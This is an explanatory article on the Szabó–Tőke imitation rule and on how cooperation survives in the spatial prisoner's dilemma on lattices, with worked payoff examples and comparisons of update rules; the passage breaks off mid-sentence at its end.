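# The Szabó–Tőke imitation rule and the survival of cooperation in the spatial prisoner's dilemma

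## The prisoner's dilemma on a lattice

The Szabó–Tőke rule is a simple model of imitation from evolutionary game theory, which studies how behaviour spreads through a population whose members copy or inherit whatever has earned high payoffs. In *Evolutionary prisoner's dilemma game on a square lattice* (1998), György Szabó and Csaba Tőke applied the rule to players on a grid who play the prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours and occasionally copy one of them. Cooperation often persists on the grid if the temptation to cheat stays below a certain threshold, although the usual theory predicts that it will vanish.

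### The game and its payoffs

Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Two cooperators each receive the reward R, and two defectors each receive the punishment P. When one defects and the other cooperates, the defector receives the temptation T and the cooperator receives the sucker's payoff S. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. Most authors add the condition 2R > T + S, so that two players who always cooperate do better than two who take turns exploiting each other.

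Schweitzer, Behera and Mühlenbein (2002), in *Evolution of Cooperation in a Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma*, give the customary values T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. Against a cooperator, a player earns 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. Against a defector, a player earns 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting therefore earns more whatever the other player does, but two players who both defect get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

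The same comparison applies to a well-mixed population, where anyone may meet anyone. If a share ρ of the players cooperate, a cooperator earns ρR + (1 − ρ)S on average and a defector earns ρT + (1 − ρ)P. The defector earns more at any ρ because T > R and P > S. *Game theory and physics* (Hauert and Szabó, 2005) shows that if each type grows or shrinks according to how its earnings compare with the population's average, cooperators die out whatever their initial share.

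Adding the same amount to all four payoffs, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, doesn't change any comparison between players, as long as everyone plays the same number of games. One can therefore fix P at 0 and R at 1, which turns the customary values into T = 2, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −1/2 and leaves only T and S free. The biologists Martin Nowak and Robert May, whose model is the direct ancestor of Szabó and Tőke's, also set S to 0, leaving only the temptation T, which they called b. A defector earns b against a cooperator, two cooperators earn 1 each, and every other payoff is 0. The condition 2R > T + S keeps b below 2.

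This one-parameter game is the weak prisoner's dilemma. A cooperator who meets a defector gets 0 and would also get 0 by defecting, so defecting against a defector is no better than cooperating. Szabó and Fáth point out in their review of the field, *Evolutionary games on graphs*, that a cooperator paired with a defector is therefore a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing alone. Schweitzer and colleagues note that these payoffs do not strictly meet the conditions of the dilemma. The weak game is on the border with the snowdrift game, where S is larger than P and a player does better by cooperating even with a defector.

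There are two reasons to accept the shortcut of setting S to zero. Nowak and May found that the game on a grid behaved qualitatively the same when S was slightly below zero, and cooperators in the weak version still die out in a well-mixed population, since they earn ρ where defectors earn bρ. But the weak version omits any serious penalty for being exploited. A cooperator among four defectors scores 0, whereas it would lose 2 points with the rescaled customary payoffs. Alfaro and Sanjuán (2023), in *Hamming distance as a measure of spatial chaos in evolutionary games*, used Nowak and May's payoffs to replicate their results, but thought the dilemma was better represented by the donor–recipient game, in which a cooperator gives up some of its own payoff to benefit someone else.

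### Nowak and May's lattice

Every site of a square lattice holds one player, who does not move. Each player has z neighbours, where z is four if only the adjacent sites to the north, south, east and west count, and eight if the diagonal ones count too. Simulations usually join opposite edges of the lattice so that nobody sits at a border. Each player plays one game with every neighbour and adds up the payoffs. With k cooperating neighbours, a defector earns kb and a cooperator earns k.

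Some authors, including Szabó and Tőke, also let each player play one game against itself. Nowak and Sigmund (1999), in *Games on Grids*, connect this self-play with the computer tournaments of the political scientist Robert Axelrod, in which every strategy also met a copy of itself. Self-play adds 1 to every cooperator's total and nothing to a defector's. This helps cooperators, so values of b from models with and without self-play are not directly comparable.

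Axelrod had already put players on a grid, but his played repeatedly and could retaliate. In papers published in 1992 and 1993, Nowak and May studied players without memory, who are either cooperators, who always cooperate, or defectors, who always defect. After each round, every player simultaneously adopts the strategy of the highest scorer among itself and its neighbours. Chance plays no part after the starting state, so the model is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change together according to a fixed rule. With eight neighbours, a player's next strategy depends on 25 cells, because each neighbour's score depends on its own neighbours.

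Nowak (2006), in the textbook chapter *Spatial Games*, works out what happens to one defector among cooperators, with eight neighbours and no self-play. The defector earns 8b, the cooperators next to it earn 7, and those further out earn 8. If b exceeds 1, the defector outscores them all, and its eight neighbours defect in the next round. The nine defectors then earn less than 8b each because they neighbour one another. Those at the corners of the 3 × 3 block have five cooperating neighbours and earn 5b, those in the middle of a side earn 3b, and the one at the centre earns nothing. The cooperators bordering the block earn 5, 6 or 7, and those behind them earn 8. The next step depends on whether b is above or below 6/5, 7/5 and 8/5, the values at which 5b equals 6, 7 and 8.

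| Temptation b | One defector among cooperators | Random starting state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6/5 | grows to a block of nine, then shrinks back to one | mostly cooperators, with separate lines of defectors |
| 6/5 to 7/5 | nine, then a cross of five, then one again | the defectors' lines begin to join; at b = 1.35 they form a pulsing network |
| 7/5 to 8/5 | the block of nine stays as it is | a static network of defectors in a cooperative majority (b = 1.55) |
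| 8/5 to 5/3 | the block grows, gaining at corners and losing along straight edges | moving clusters of cooperators, about 30% of players |
| just above 5/3 | the block grows | mostly defectors, with a few frozen clusters of cooperators (b = 1.70) |

When b is between 8/5 and 5/3, neither cooperators nor defectors can eliminate the other. On a long straight front, a cooperator has five cooperating neighbours and earns 5, while the defector opposite has three and earns 3b, so cooperators advance if b is below 5/3. A defector at the corner of a block earns 5b, compared with 8 for a cooperator surrounded by cooperators, so defectors advance there if b exceeds 8/5. Self-play adds one to each cooperator's total, which changes these comparisons to 3b against 6 and 5b against 9 and moves the window to 9/5 < b < 2. Nowak and Sigmund report that in this window the share of cooperators converged to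 about 0.318 from many starting states, including a random mixture and a single defector.

All the sudden changes in the model arise in this way. Defectors' totals are whole multiples of b and cooperators' totals are whole numbers, so the result of a comparison can change only where b equals a ratio of two small whole numbers. Szabó and Fáth call these ratios break points. With eight neighbours and no self-play, there are ten between 1 and 2, from 8/7 up to 7/4. Between one break point and the next, changing b does not affect how any cell evolves from a given starting state.

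Outside the window of permanent conflict, the outcome depends a good deal on the starting state. Szabó and Fáth ran the automaton on a million sites, ten times for each starting share of cooperators. At b = 1.35 the lattice settled into a frozen or blinking pattern whose share of cooperators depended on the starting share. When the starting share was low, the results also varied widely between runs, because cooperators survive in compact groups and a sparse random start rarely contains one.

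Aydogmus (2026), in *From Local Payoffs to Global Instabilities*, ran pairs of lattices that differed at only a few sites and measured whether the difference grew, a sign of chaos. He gave each player four neighbours and let both T and S vary. The borders of the chaotic region fell along lines where a cooperator and a defector competing at the edge of some small pattern earn equal payoffs. Which lines formed the borders depended on whether 20%, 50% or 80% of players cooperated at the start. He also found a regime in which tiny disturbances die away but larger ones sustain the chaos, so whether a given b produces chaos can depend on the size of the disturbance.

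In the chaotic window, a single initial defector produces patterns that grow into symmetrical carpets, which Nowak and May called dynamic fractals. *Dynamic fractals in spatial evolutionary games* (2017) also uses the term, but gives the patterns a dimension of 2, the same as the plane they lie in. Alfaro and Sanjuán reproduced the patterns and said they are not fractals. Whether the patterns are called fractals does not affect the survival of cooperators.

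### All at once or one at a time

In Nowak and May's model, all players update their strategies simultaneously. The alternative is to update one randomly chosen player at a time. With N players, N of these updates count as one generation, which keeps time comparable between the two schemes. In intermediate cases, each player applies the update rule with probability μ in each round. Setting μ = 1 gives simultaneous updating, and the model approaches one-at-a-time updating as μ approaches 0.

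In 1993 Huberman and Glance argued in *Evolutionary Games and Computer Simulations* that Nowak and May's result depended on simultaneous updating. Simultaneous updating assumes a shared clock, but in most social systems people act at different times, on information that may be late or wrong. Huberman and Glance repeated one of Nowak and May's experiments, which included self-play and started with a single defector in the middle of a 99 × 99 lattice of cooperators. With simultaneous updating they got the same symmetrical, carpet-like pattern. When players updated one at a time, by the same copy-the-best rule, every player was defecting within about a hundred generations. They reported that this happened whenever the starting state contained even one defector.

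The order of updating matters because changing one site at a time breaks up the straight lines along which cooperators gain. Suppose, on the same long straight front with eight neighbours and no self-play, one defector converts before the others. The defectors on either side of it now have four cooperating neighbours instead of three and earn 4b, while no cooperator next to the convert earns more than 6. If b is above 3/2, the convert goes back to defecting when it is next picked. If the whole row had converted together, no defector would have gained a fourth cooperating neighbour. Nowak makes the general point that irregular boundaries favour defectors.

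Huberman and Glance were right about large temptations but wrong to generalise. Nowak and two colleagues replied in 1994 with a wider set of simulations, which Nowak and Sigmund summarise. In these, each candidate's chance of taking over a site is proportional to its score raised to a power m. A very large m restores the original rule, in which the best scorer nearby always takes over, and m = 0 gives every candidate an equal chance. With very large m, coexistence at high temptation did depend on simultaneous updating. But cooperators persisted under both schemes over substantial parts of the range, and at m = 1 they persisted for more values of b when players updated one at a time, although the range in which they persist at m = 1 is small under either scheme. In a further example from Nowak's textbook, a block of nine cooperators spreads through a world of defectors at b = 1.59, even though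 only one randomly chosen player updates at each step.

Simultaneous updating can also be realistic, and Szabó and Fáth give the example of species with clearly separate generations or with seasons that synchronise reproduction. When Huberman and Glance let players act one at a time on out-of-date scores, cooperation returned and increased with the delay. They did not think this rescued the original model, because the delayed version still behaved differently from the simultaneous one.

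Szabó and Tőke then took up the problem. They cite Huberman and Glance as support for the view that coexistence does not depend on whether time is discrete or continuous, which is nearly the reverse of what those two had found, but their model does address the objection. They kept the payoffs 1, b, 0 and 0 and self-play, and ran versions with four and eight neighbours. They dropped synchronous updating and the rule that players always copy the best scorer. Instead, one randomly chosen player at a time looks at one randomly chosen neighbour and copies that neighbour with a probability that rises with the neighbour's lead in payoff. Players occasionally copy someone who is doing worse. Szabó and Tőke asked how much of the coexistence that Nowak and May had seen would survive random updating and fallible copying, and up to what level of temptation.

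## The rule for copying a neighbour

Szabó and Tőke start with a random mixture of cooperators and defectors on the lattice and then repeat the same few steps:

1. Pick a player X at random.
2. Pick one of X's neighbours, Y, with the same chance for each neighbour.
3. Add up what X earns from all its games and what Y earns from all of Y's. Call the totals E_X and E_Y.
4. Let X take over Y's strategy with probability W. Otherwise X keeps its own.
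5. If X has changed, work out the new payoffs of X and its neighbours. Go back to the first step.

The probability is

W = 1 / (1 + exp[(E_X − E_Y)/K])

where exp[x] means e (about 2.718) to the power x, and K, the noise, is a positive number that controls how often players copy someone who earns less. As many attempts as there are players make up one sweep, the unit of time in the simulations. An attempt between two players with the same strategy changes nothing, so everything happens where a cooperator and a defector are neighbours.

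Suppose that each player has four neighbours and no game against itself, and that b = 1.05. A defector with one cooperating neighbour earns 1.05. If that neighbour has two cooperating neighbours of its own, it earns 2, and the defector is 0.95 behind. What happens when one of them looks at the other depends on K:

| Noise K | Defector copies cooperator | Cooperator copies defector | Odds in favour of the higher earner |
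|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9999 | 0.0001 | about 13,400 to 1 |
| 0.4 | 0.915 | 0.085 | 10.8 to 1 |
| 1.2 | 0.688 | 0.312 | 2.2 to 1 |

The two probabilities in each row add up to 1. This is true for any pair of payoffs, because swapping X and Y only reverses the sign of the exponent. The ratio of the two probabilities is the odds in the last column, exp[(payoff difference)/K], so each additional point of payoff difference multiplies the odds by the same factor.

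Because of this symmetry, and because X and Y have the same number of neighbours and so are equally likely to look at each other, half of the many attempts between a cooperator and a defector will end in a change of strategy, whatever the gap in payoff. Payoffs affect only the direction of the change. A border between cooperators and defectors therefore never stops moving, so the frozen patterns of Nowak and May's lattice can't occur here.

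The players are also short-sighted. X considers what Y earns now among Y's neighbours and ignores what Y's strategy would earn among X's own. The defector in the example has only one cooperating neighbour, so if it copies the cooperator it will earn 1, less than the 1.05 it earned before.

### What K measures

K is measured in the same units as payoff, and Szabó and Tőke describe it as the range of payoff differences within which "irrational" copying typically appears. When two neighbours' payoffs differ by K, the higher earner copies the lower in 27% of the strategy changes between them. That share falls to 5% when the difference is 3K and to less than 1% when it is 5K.

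In the limit as K goes to 0, players always copy a neighbour who earns more and never one who earns less. The player and the neighbour are still chosen at random, so the process stays random even at K = 0. Under the formula, a player copies a neighbour who earns the same half the time, no matter how small K is, while Szabó and Tőke's version for K = 0 requires the neighbour to earn strictly more. This difference rarely matters, because a neighbouring cooperator and defector can tie only at the break points, where a multiple of b is a whole number.

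At the other extreme, when K is very large, payoffs stop mattering and each attempt to copy a neighbour succeeds with probability 1/2. Apart from running at half the speed, this is the voter model, in which people occasionally adopt a random neighbour's opinion. A strategy that k of the N players hold at the start then takes over the whole lattice with probability k/N. *Evolutionary dynamics of any multiplayer game on regular graphs* treats weak selection, the case of very large K, as the voter model with a small effect of the game added. Random drift alone can bring players with the same strategy together, so clusters of cooperators in a simulation are not in themselves evidence that clustering benefits them.

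K is measured in units of payoff, so its effect depends on the size of the payoffs. Nowak and May's players copy whoever earned most, so multiplying all payoffs by 10 would not affect them. Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2009), in *Evolutionary game theory*, point out that such rescaling does affect the Szabó–Tőke rule, where it amounts to changing the strength of selection. The customary payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 have gaps twice as large as their rescaled version 2, 1, 0 and −1/2, so K = 0.8 with the first set has the same effect as K = 0.4 with the second.

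The probability of copying also depends on whether players add up their payoffs or average them. In the example, K = 0.4 gave the defector a probability of 0.915 of copying. If both players divided their earnings by their four games, the gap would shrink from 0.95 to about 0.24 and the probability would fall to 0.644. To get the same behaviour with averages, K would have to be 0.1, or 0.05 with eight neighbours. Self-play also changes the probability. Without self-play, a single defector among cooperators earns 4.2 when b = 1.05, and its neighbours earn 3. At K = 0.4, a neighbour that compares itself with the defector copies it with probability 0.95. With self-play the neighbours earn 4, and the probability drops to 0.62.

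The effect of a given K depends on the size of the payoffs. *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation* (Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco, 2006) considers 20 players who each play all 19 others, with T = 4, R = 3, P = 2 and S = 1. A defector always earns 21 more than a cooperator. If ten players cooperate at the start, the probability that cooperation takes over is about 0.11 when K = 100 and less than one in a billion when K = 10. On a lattice with four neighbours and b = 1.05, K = 10 would make copying nearly random, because even a neighbour with the largest possible lead, 4.2, would be copied with a probability of only 0.60.

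### Where the formula came from

The function comes from physics, where it is called the Fermi distribution and gives the probability that a particle occupies a state of a given energy. A closely related function appears in Roy Glauber's 1963 model of magnets, in which a randomly chosen atom flips its magnetic direction with a probability that depends on how much the flip would change the system's energy. Temperature plays the role in these functions that K plays in the imitation rule.

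In economics, Lawrence Blume brought this kind of random choice to the lattice in *The statistical mechanics of strategic interaction* (1993). In that paper, the logarithm of the odds of choosing one action over another is proportional to the difference in payoff, which is the odds formula above with 1/K as the constant of proportionality. Blume (1995), in *Population Games*, says he introduced this rule, which he calls log-linear choice, to study players who interact only locally, and he traces this way of modelling random choice to the psychologist Louis Thurstone in 1927.

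Blume (1993), in *The Statistical Mechanics of Best-Response Strategy Revision*, describes a setting much like Szabó and Tőke's. Players sit on a square lattice, add up their payoffs against all their neighbours, and reconsider their actions one at a time, each at its own random times. But Blume's players compare the actions open to them, given what their neighbours are doing, without looking at what their neighbours earn or copying anyone.

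Szabó and Tőke presented their rule as a slight modification of the score-weighted rule that Nowak and two colleagues had used. They gave two reasons for the change, neither of which came from evidence on how people or animals learn. The first was that players need less intelligence, since X has to know only its own total and that of one neighbour. The second was that the rule is convenient for a method of calculation that estimates how often each small pattern of neighbouring sites occurs. With four neighbours, a copying attempt depends on the strategies of 8 players (X, Y and the other three neighbours of each), whereas copying the best scorer nearby depends on the strategies of 13.

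Traulsen and colleagues named the process "pairwise comparison" in 2006, citing Blume as well as Szabó and Tőke for the function. They wanted a single parameter that would take a finite, well-mixed population from random drift to strict copying of the better player. They called 1/K the intensity of selection, and later papers usually write it as β. In some versions only the first player can switch, and in others either player can. *Fixation times in evolutionary games under weak selection* (2008) notes that letting both switch doubles the speed of the process, which affects how long a takeover lasts but not who wins. The process is also still called "Fermi", but the name does not always imply a lattice. *The Cooperation Ceiling* (2026) uses "Fermi imitation dynamics" for a version in which both players are drawn at random from the whole population.

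The noise can represent either players' mistakes or random variation in their payoffs. In *How Noise Matters*, Blume (1994) contrasts log-linear choice, in which mistakes are rarer the more payoff they lose the player, with a model in which players err with a fixed probability regardless of the loss. On Blume's other reading, players always choose what is best for them at that moment, but their payoffs contain a random component that the modeller can't see. Traulsen and colleagues make a related point about copying, that random variation in payoffs from one game to the next has roughly the same effect as changing K. Observing the choices alone would not reveal whether a large K came from careless players or from fluctuating payoffs.

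### Other rules for changing strategy

*Imitate-the-best*, which Roca and colleagues call unconditional imitation, is Nowak and May's rule of adopting the highest scorer's strategy. *Imitate if better* is the Szabó–Tőke rule at K = 0, where a player copies a randomly chosen neighbour if that neighbour earns more.

In *proportional imitation*, the player again picks one neighbour at random and never copies one who earns the same or less. If the neighbour earns more, the probability of copying is the difference in earnings divided by the largest possible difference, which is 4b with four neighbours and S = 0. Szabó and Fáth show that in a large well-mixed population this rule leads exactly to the replicator equation, in which a strategy grows or shrinks according to how its earnings compare with the average. Roca and colleagues therefore treat it as the correct rule for studying how a network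 changes the outcome of the replicator equation, since any other rule would also change the way of learning.

The *Moran process* comes from population genetics and involves no decisions. One individual reproduces, with a probability proportional to its fitness, and its offspring replaces a random member of the population. Szabó and Fáth observe that this is still mathematically a kind of imitation, since one member of a population of constant size ends up with the strategy of another. Roca and colleagues use a local version for networks, in which a player takes the strategy of a neighbour, or keeps its own, with probabilities proportional to the payoffs.

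Under *logit best response*, Blume's rule, a player works out what it would earn with each strategy against its neighbours' current strategies, and picks each strategy with a probability proportional to exp[payoff/K]. *Asymmetric Evolutionary Games* writes the copying probability in the same form, as exp[E_Y/K] divided by exp[E_X/K] + exp[E_Y/K], but here the two payoffs belong to two players rather than to one player's two options.

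The rules give quite different results for the defector from the first example, who earns 1.05 and has one cooperating neighbour who earns 2. Suppose its other three neighbours are defectors, one earning 1.05 and two earning nothing. When its turn comes, it becomes a cooperator with the following probability under each rule.

| Rule | What the player compares | Probability of becoming a cooperator |
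|---|---|---|
| Imitate-the-best | its own payoff and those of all neighbours | 1 |
| Moran process, local version | its own payoff and those of all neighbours | 0.488 |
| Logit best response, K = 0.4 | its own payoff with each strategy | 0.469 |
| Imitate if better | its own payoff and that of one neighbour | 0.25 |
| Szabó–Tőke, K = 0.4 | its own payoff and that of one neighbour | 0.229 |
| Proportional imitation | its own payoff and that of one neighbour | 0.057 |

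The last three figures are low partly because the defector has only one chance in four of looking at the cooperator. The logit figure doesn't depend on the neighbour's payoff. It is just under one half because the defector would get 1 by cooperating and 1.05 by defecting, a difference that is small compared with K.

The Moran process and the Szabó–Tőke rule also respond in opposite ways to multiplying all payoffs by a constant and adding a constant to them. In the Moran process, a player with a total of 2 is 1.9 times as likely to reproduce as one with 1.05. Multiplying all totals by 10 doesn't change that ratio, but adding 10 to them lowers it to 1.09. Under the Szabó–Tőke rule, adding 10 changes nothing, but multiplying by 10 raises the odds that the lower-scoring player copies the higher-scoring one, at K = 0.4, from 10.8 to 1 to about twenty billion to 1.

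The two can nonetheless agree. *Universality of weak selection* (Wu, Altrock and colleagues, 2010) considers a Moran process in which fitness is exp(payoff/K). One type's advantage over the other is then exactly exp[(payoff difference)/K], as it is with copying, so a single newcomer in a well-mixed population has the same chance of taking over in both processes.

Wu and colleagues also studied how much the exact shape of the copying function matters in well-mixed populations under weak selection. They considered any function that gives equal earners some chance of copying each other and rises with the payoff difference at that point. Once the scale of K is adjusted, all such functions give a newcomer the same chance of taking over, up to second order in the strength of selection. Szabó and Hauert, for instance, had used a version with a constant α in the exponent. If α is positive, equal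 earners copy each other less than half the time, which under weak selection has the same effect as stronger selection. A function that is flat where the payoffs are equal, such as one that depends on the cube of the difference, does not fit this pattern.

This argument applies only when K is large. With K = 0.4 and total payoffs that often differ by a point or more, selection on the lattice is not weak, so the argument doesn't show whether another copying function would give the same threshold.

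### Copying and logit response in a well-mixed population

Copying and logit response can use the same function, the same K and the same game and still lead to very different outcomes. Consider a population in which each player plays four random partners from the whole population, with b = 1.05, K = 0.4 and no self-play. If a share ρ of the players cooperate, cooperators earn 4ρ on average and defectors earn 4.2ρ, so defectors lead by 0.2ρ.

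Take copying first. The share of cooperators goes up when a defector looks at a cooperator and copies it, and goes down when a cooperator looks at a defector and copies it. Both kinds of meeting happen with probability ρ(1 − ρ), so the change per sweep is ρ(1 − ρ) times the difference between the two copying probabilities. Traulsen and colleagues write this as

change in ρ per sweep = ρ(1 − ρ) tanh[(E_C − E_D)/(2K)]

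where E_C and E_D are the payoffs of cooperators and defectors, and tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1 and has the same sign as its argument. *Evolutionary dynamics, intrinsic noise and cycles of co-operation* (2010) notes that this is not the standard replicator equation. With two strategies, though, the difference affects only the speed, because both equations favour whichever strategy earns more.

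Here the argument of tanh is −0.25ρ, which is negative as long as there are any cooperators. Starting from one half, the share of cooperators falls by about three percentage points in the first sweep. The decline then slows, because defectors' advantage comes from exploiting cooperators and shrinks as cooperators become rare. After about 400 sweeps, 1% of the players still cooperate, but the share keeps falling to zero.

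With logit response, players who reconsider choose afresh, and the share settles where the proportion choosing cooperation equals the proportion already cooperating:

ρ = 1 / (1 + exp[0.2ρ/0.4])

The solution is a cooperating fraction of about 0.445. Below this fraction, more players switch to cooperation than away from it. Even if every player defects, the next one to reconsider would cooperate with probability one half.

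This apparent success for cooperation comes mostly from the weak prisoner's dilemma, in which a player facing a defector earns the same whether it cooperates or defects. When nearly everyone defects, players therefore have no reason to prefer either strategy and choose between them with equal probability. If S were −1/2, as in the rescaled customary payoffs, the share of cooperators under logit response would settle at about 0.007. It would not reach zero, because a player who picks from all the strategies sometimes picks one that none of its neighbours uses.

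Fixed neighbours don't help cooperators under logit response either. Szabó and Fáth show that in a large class of games, including this one, the long-run distribution under logit response has the same form as that of a magnet at temperature K. In the weak prisoner's dilemma, a player with k cooperating neighbours gives up (b − 1)k by cooperating, so each pair of neighbouring cooperators multiplies a pattern's probability by exp[−(b − 1)/K], which is 0.88 for b = 1.05 and K = 0.4. Cooperators who sit together have the most to gain from defecting, and players respond to that gain when they compare their own two options but not when they copy a neighbour.

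Copying can never bring back a strategy that has died out, so a population made up entirely of cooperators or entirely of defectors stays that way. These two states are called absorbing. Szabó and Fáth note that any finite population that changes only by imitation will eventually reach one of them, unless players occasionally switch at random, as they would with mutation. Strictly speaking, then, cooperators and defectors can't coexist forever on a finite lattice through copying alone. Where the two hold each other in check, however, the time before one dies out grows very rapidly with the number of players. Szabó and Tőke simulated lattices of between 40,000 and a million players and measured the steady share of cooperators during that time.

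## Why fixed neighbours can keep cooperators alive

A cooperator on the lattice can earn more than the defector next to it, because it may have other cooperators around it that the defector lacks. If players tend to copy whoever earns more, cooperation can then spread. This explanation has four premises:

1. Players keep the same neighbours.
2. They copy the players they play with.
3. Their payoffs add up over several neighbours.
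4. The network is more than a line.

One can test each premise by removing it and checking whether cooperators still survive. The second and fourth premises are stricter than necessary. Unless stated otherwise, the calculations use four neighbours, no self-play, b = 1.05 and K = 0.4.

### Without fixed neighbours

Suppose that everyone still plays z games but meets new partners each time, drawn at random from a large population. If a share ρ of the players cooperate, cooperators earn U_C = zρ on average and defectors earn U_D = bzρ. With time t in sweeps, the tanh equation for copying in a well-mixed population then reads

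dρ/dt = −ρ(1 − ρ) tanh[(U_D − U_C)/2K]

In a well-mixed population, the defectors' lead, U_D − U_C, is (b − 1)zρ, which is positive whenever b exceeds 1 and any cooperators are left. The imitation rule divides this lead by K, so more noise slows the cooperators' decline but can't reverse it, and ρ falls to zero for every K. If b is below 1, cooperators take over instead. The threshold is therefore b = 1 at any noise level. Szabó, Vukov and Szolnoki compare their lattices against this baseline in *Phase diagrams for an evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemma game on two-dimensional lattices*.

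The speed at which cooperators vanish depends heavily on the sucker's payoff, S. With S = 0, the share of cooperators after t sweeps is roughly 2K/[z(b − 1)t] once they are rare. That is 4/t here, so falling from 1% to 0.5% takes another 400 sweeps. With S = −1/2, defectors would still score about 2 points more than cooperators however rare cooperators became, and the share would halve in less than one sweep.

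The equation uses average payoffs, although some cooperators will happen to meet several cooperators and some defectors will meet none. These chance differences don't keep cooperators alive, because both types draw partners from the same pool. Whenever a pair of draws favours the cooperator, the same draws with the roles swapped are equally likely, and each cooperating partner is worth more to a defector.

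*The Cooperation Ceiling*, a paper from July 2026, proves a limit on cooperation in well-mixed populations of any size, even when members have different payoffs. If every defector earns more than every cooperator whenever both are present, cooperators make up at most half the population on average in the long run. The model assumes that players also switch strategy at random now and then, with no bias towards either, so neither strategy disappears for good. The proof compares this process with one in which everybody earns the same. The two strategies then differ only in name, so each averages exactly half the population, and giving defectors higher payoffs can only lower the cooperators' share.

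The same paper also checks the public goods game numerically. In this game, players pay into a pot that grows by a factor r and is then split equally. None of 28,000 combinations of settings for the Szabó–Tőke copying probability, with two to eight players, exceeded one half, and neither did simulations with up to 100 players. The ceiling holds even when r is larger than the number of players, where each player would gain by contributing. This is because a player who copies compares itself with others and ignores what it would earn by switching. A rule under which players do compare their own two options exceeded one half in 90% of the combinations with r that high, and in none with r below the number of players.

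The theorem's condition holds in the weak prisoner's dilemma when everyone plays everyone, because a defector earns b from every cooperator and a cooperator earns 1 from every other cooperator. The condition fails on the lattice. With b = 1.05, a defector with one cooperating neighbour earns 1.05, while that neighbour may earn 2 or 3.

Fixed neighbours, however, can help cooperators only if different players have different neighbours. If the same group of players always play one another and m of them cooperate, each defector earns bm and each cooperator earns m − 1, so defectors lead just as they do in a well-mixed population. Szabó, Vukov and Szolnoki therefore expect cooperators to have no advantage inside large groups of this kind.

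Self-play changes the result. It adds 1 to U_C, so when cooperators are rare they earn about 1 while defectors earn almost nothing, and cooperators spread even in a well-mixed population. Payoffs are equal at ρ = 1/[z(b − 1)]. With four games per player this is one half at b = 1.5, and below b = 1.25 cooperators take over entirely. Szabó and Tőke's original model included self-play, so the survival of cooperators in it is not in itself evidence that fixed neighbours help. At K = 0.5 they found that cooperators died out on the lattice once b passed 1.66, where the well-mixed equation with self-play predicts that about 38% of players would cooperate, so fixed neighbours harm cooperators in that range.

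### Copying from further away

Zhi-Xi Wu and Ying-Hai Wang (2007) tested the second premise in *Cooperation enhanced by the difference between interaction and learning neighborhoods* by separating the players one plays from the players one copies. They used the Szabó–Tőke rule with K = 0.1 on a lattice of 40,000 players. When a defector meets a cooperator in their game, the defector earns 1 + r and the cooperator gets −r, a penalty for being exploited. They kept each player's usual four partners but widened the neighbourhood from which the player picks someone to copy.

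When players updated one at a time and could copy anyone in the population, cooperators died out at every positive r. Everyone still played against the same four partners, but a copied strategy appeared at a random distance from the player who supplied it, so copying no longer built up groups of cooperators. When players could copy anyone within two steps on the lattice (12 players instead of 4), cooperators did better than in the standard model and eliminated defectors if r was small enough. Extending the copying distance to three or four steps helped cooperators only in a narrow range of r.

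The second premise is therefore too strict. For cooperators to survive, players have to copy others nearby, but not necessarily their own partners. Even the need for nearness depends on the order of updating, because with simultaneous updating cooperators survived at very small r even when players copied from the whole population.

Wu and Wang left the reason for the improvement at two steps to later work. Part of the reason may be what happens where a straight row of cooperators faces a row of defectors. Cooperators in the second row have only cooperating neighbours and earn 4, more than cooperators in the front row, and a defector that can look two steps away may copy them.

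The improvement is not general, though. Hisashi Ohtsuki and colleagues found that any mismatch between partners and models harms cooperators under several rules, including a form of imitation. Wu and Wang attribute the disagreement to the details of the updating rules and to the fact that Ohtsuki's result applies to weak selection.

### Support from several neighbours

If a cooperator and a defector compared only what they had earned from each other, the cooperator would have 0 and the defector 1.05, and the cooperator would copy the defector with probability 0.93. A cooperator can persist only if it also earns payoffs from its other neighbours.

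On the square lattice, a cooperator next to a defector has between zero and three cooperating neighbours, and the defector has between one and four. The table gives the probability that the defector copies the cooperator when it compares itself with the cooperator. If the cooperator makes the comparison instead, it copies the defector with a probability of one minus this number.

| Cooperating neighbours of the cooperator | Defector has 1 | Defector has 2 | Defector has 3 | Defector has 4 |
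|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.068 | 0.005 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.469 | 0.060 | 0.005 | below 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.915 | 0.438 | 0.053 | 0.004 |
| 3 | 0.992 | 0.905 | 0.407 | 0.047 |

The cooperator has the advantage in only three of the 16 cases, the three in which it has more cooperating neighbours than the defector. When the numbers are equal, the outcome is close to a coin toss because the defector's payoff is only 0.05 to 0.15 higher. Cooperation spreads if the three favourable cases occur often enough along the borders between the two strategies.

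Higher average earnings across the lattice don't guarantee that cooperators survive. Suppose half the players cooperate, and 52% of the average cooperator's neighbours cooperate compared with 48% of the average defector's. Cooperators then earn 2.08 on average and defectors 2.02. But strategies change only at the borders between the two groups, where every cooperator has at least one defecting neighbour. The cooperators who raise the average may be deep inside clusters, where they have no defecting neighbours to copy them.

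Having more neighbours doesn't always help cooperators. As a neighbourhood grows, it comes to resemble the whole population, and the well-mixed result returns. Szabó and Szolnoki (2008), in *Cooperation in spatial Prisoner's Dilemma with two types of players*, compared neighbourhoods of 4, 8 and 24 players at b = 1.05. They divided payoffs by the number of neighbours and set K to 0.1, which for four neighbours is the same as K = 0.4 with summed payoffs. The share of cooperators was highest with eight neighbours, where the triangles in the network also help, and cooperators died out with 24 neighbours.

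### Players on a ring

In a ring where each player has two neighbours, a cooperator next to a defector has at most one cooperating neighbour and earns at most 1. That defector has at least one cooperating neighbour and earns at least b, so it always earns more than the cooperator. Only the four table entries in the first two rows and first two columns can occur, and all of them are below one half.

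Cooperators do best when a long block of them faces a long block of defectors. At b = 1.05 and K = 0.4, the border between the blocks then moves once every two sweeps on average, and 53% of these moves favour the defectors, so they gain about one site every 32 sweeps. The border drifts in the same direction at any K. Szabó and Fáth conclude that cooperators on the ring eventually die out under any imitation rule that favours higher earners. Here too, the argument would fail with self-play, because a border cooperator would earn 2 and the border defector b.

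The ring is also harmless to cooperators once each player has two neighbours on each side instead of one. When two long blocks meet, the cooperator at the border earns 2 and the one behind it earns 3, while the defector at the border earns 2.10 and the one behind it 1.05. Three pairs of neighbours now straddle the border:

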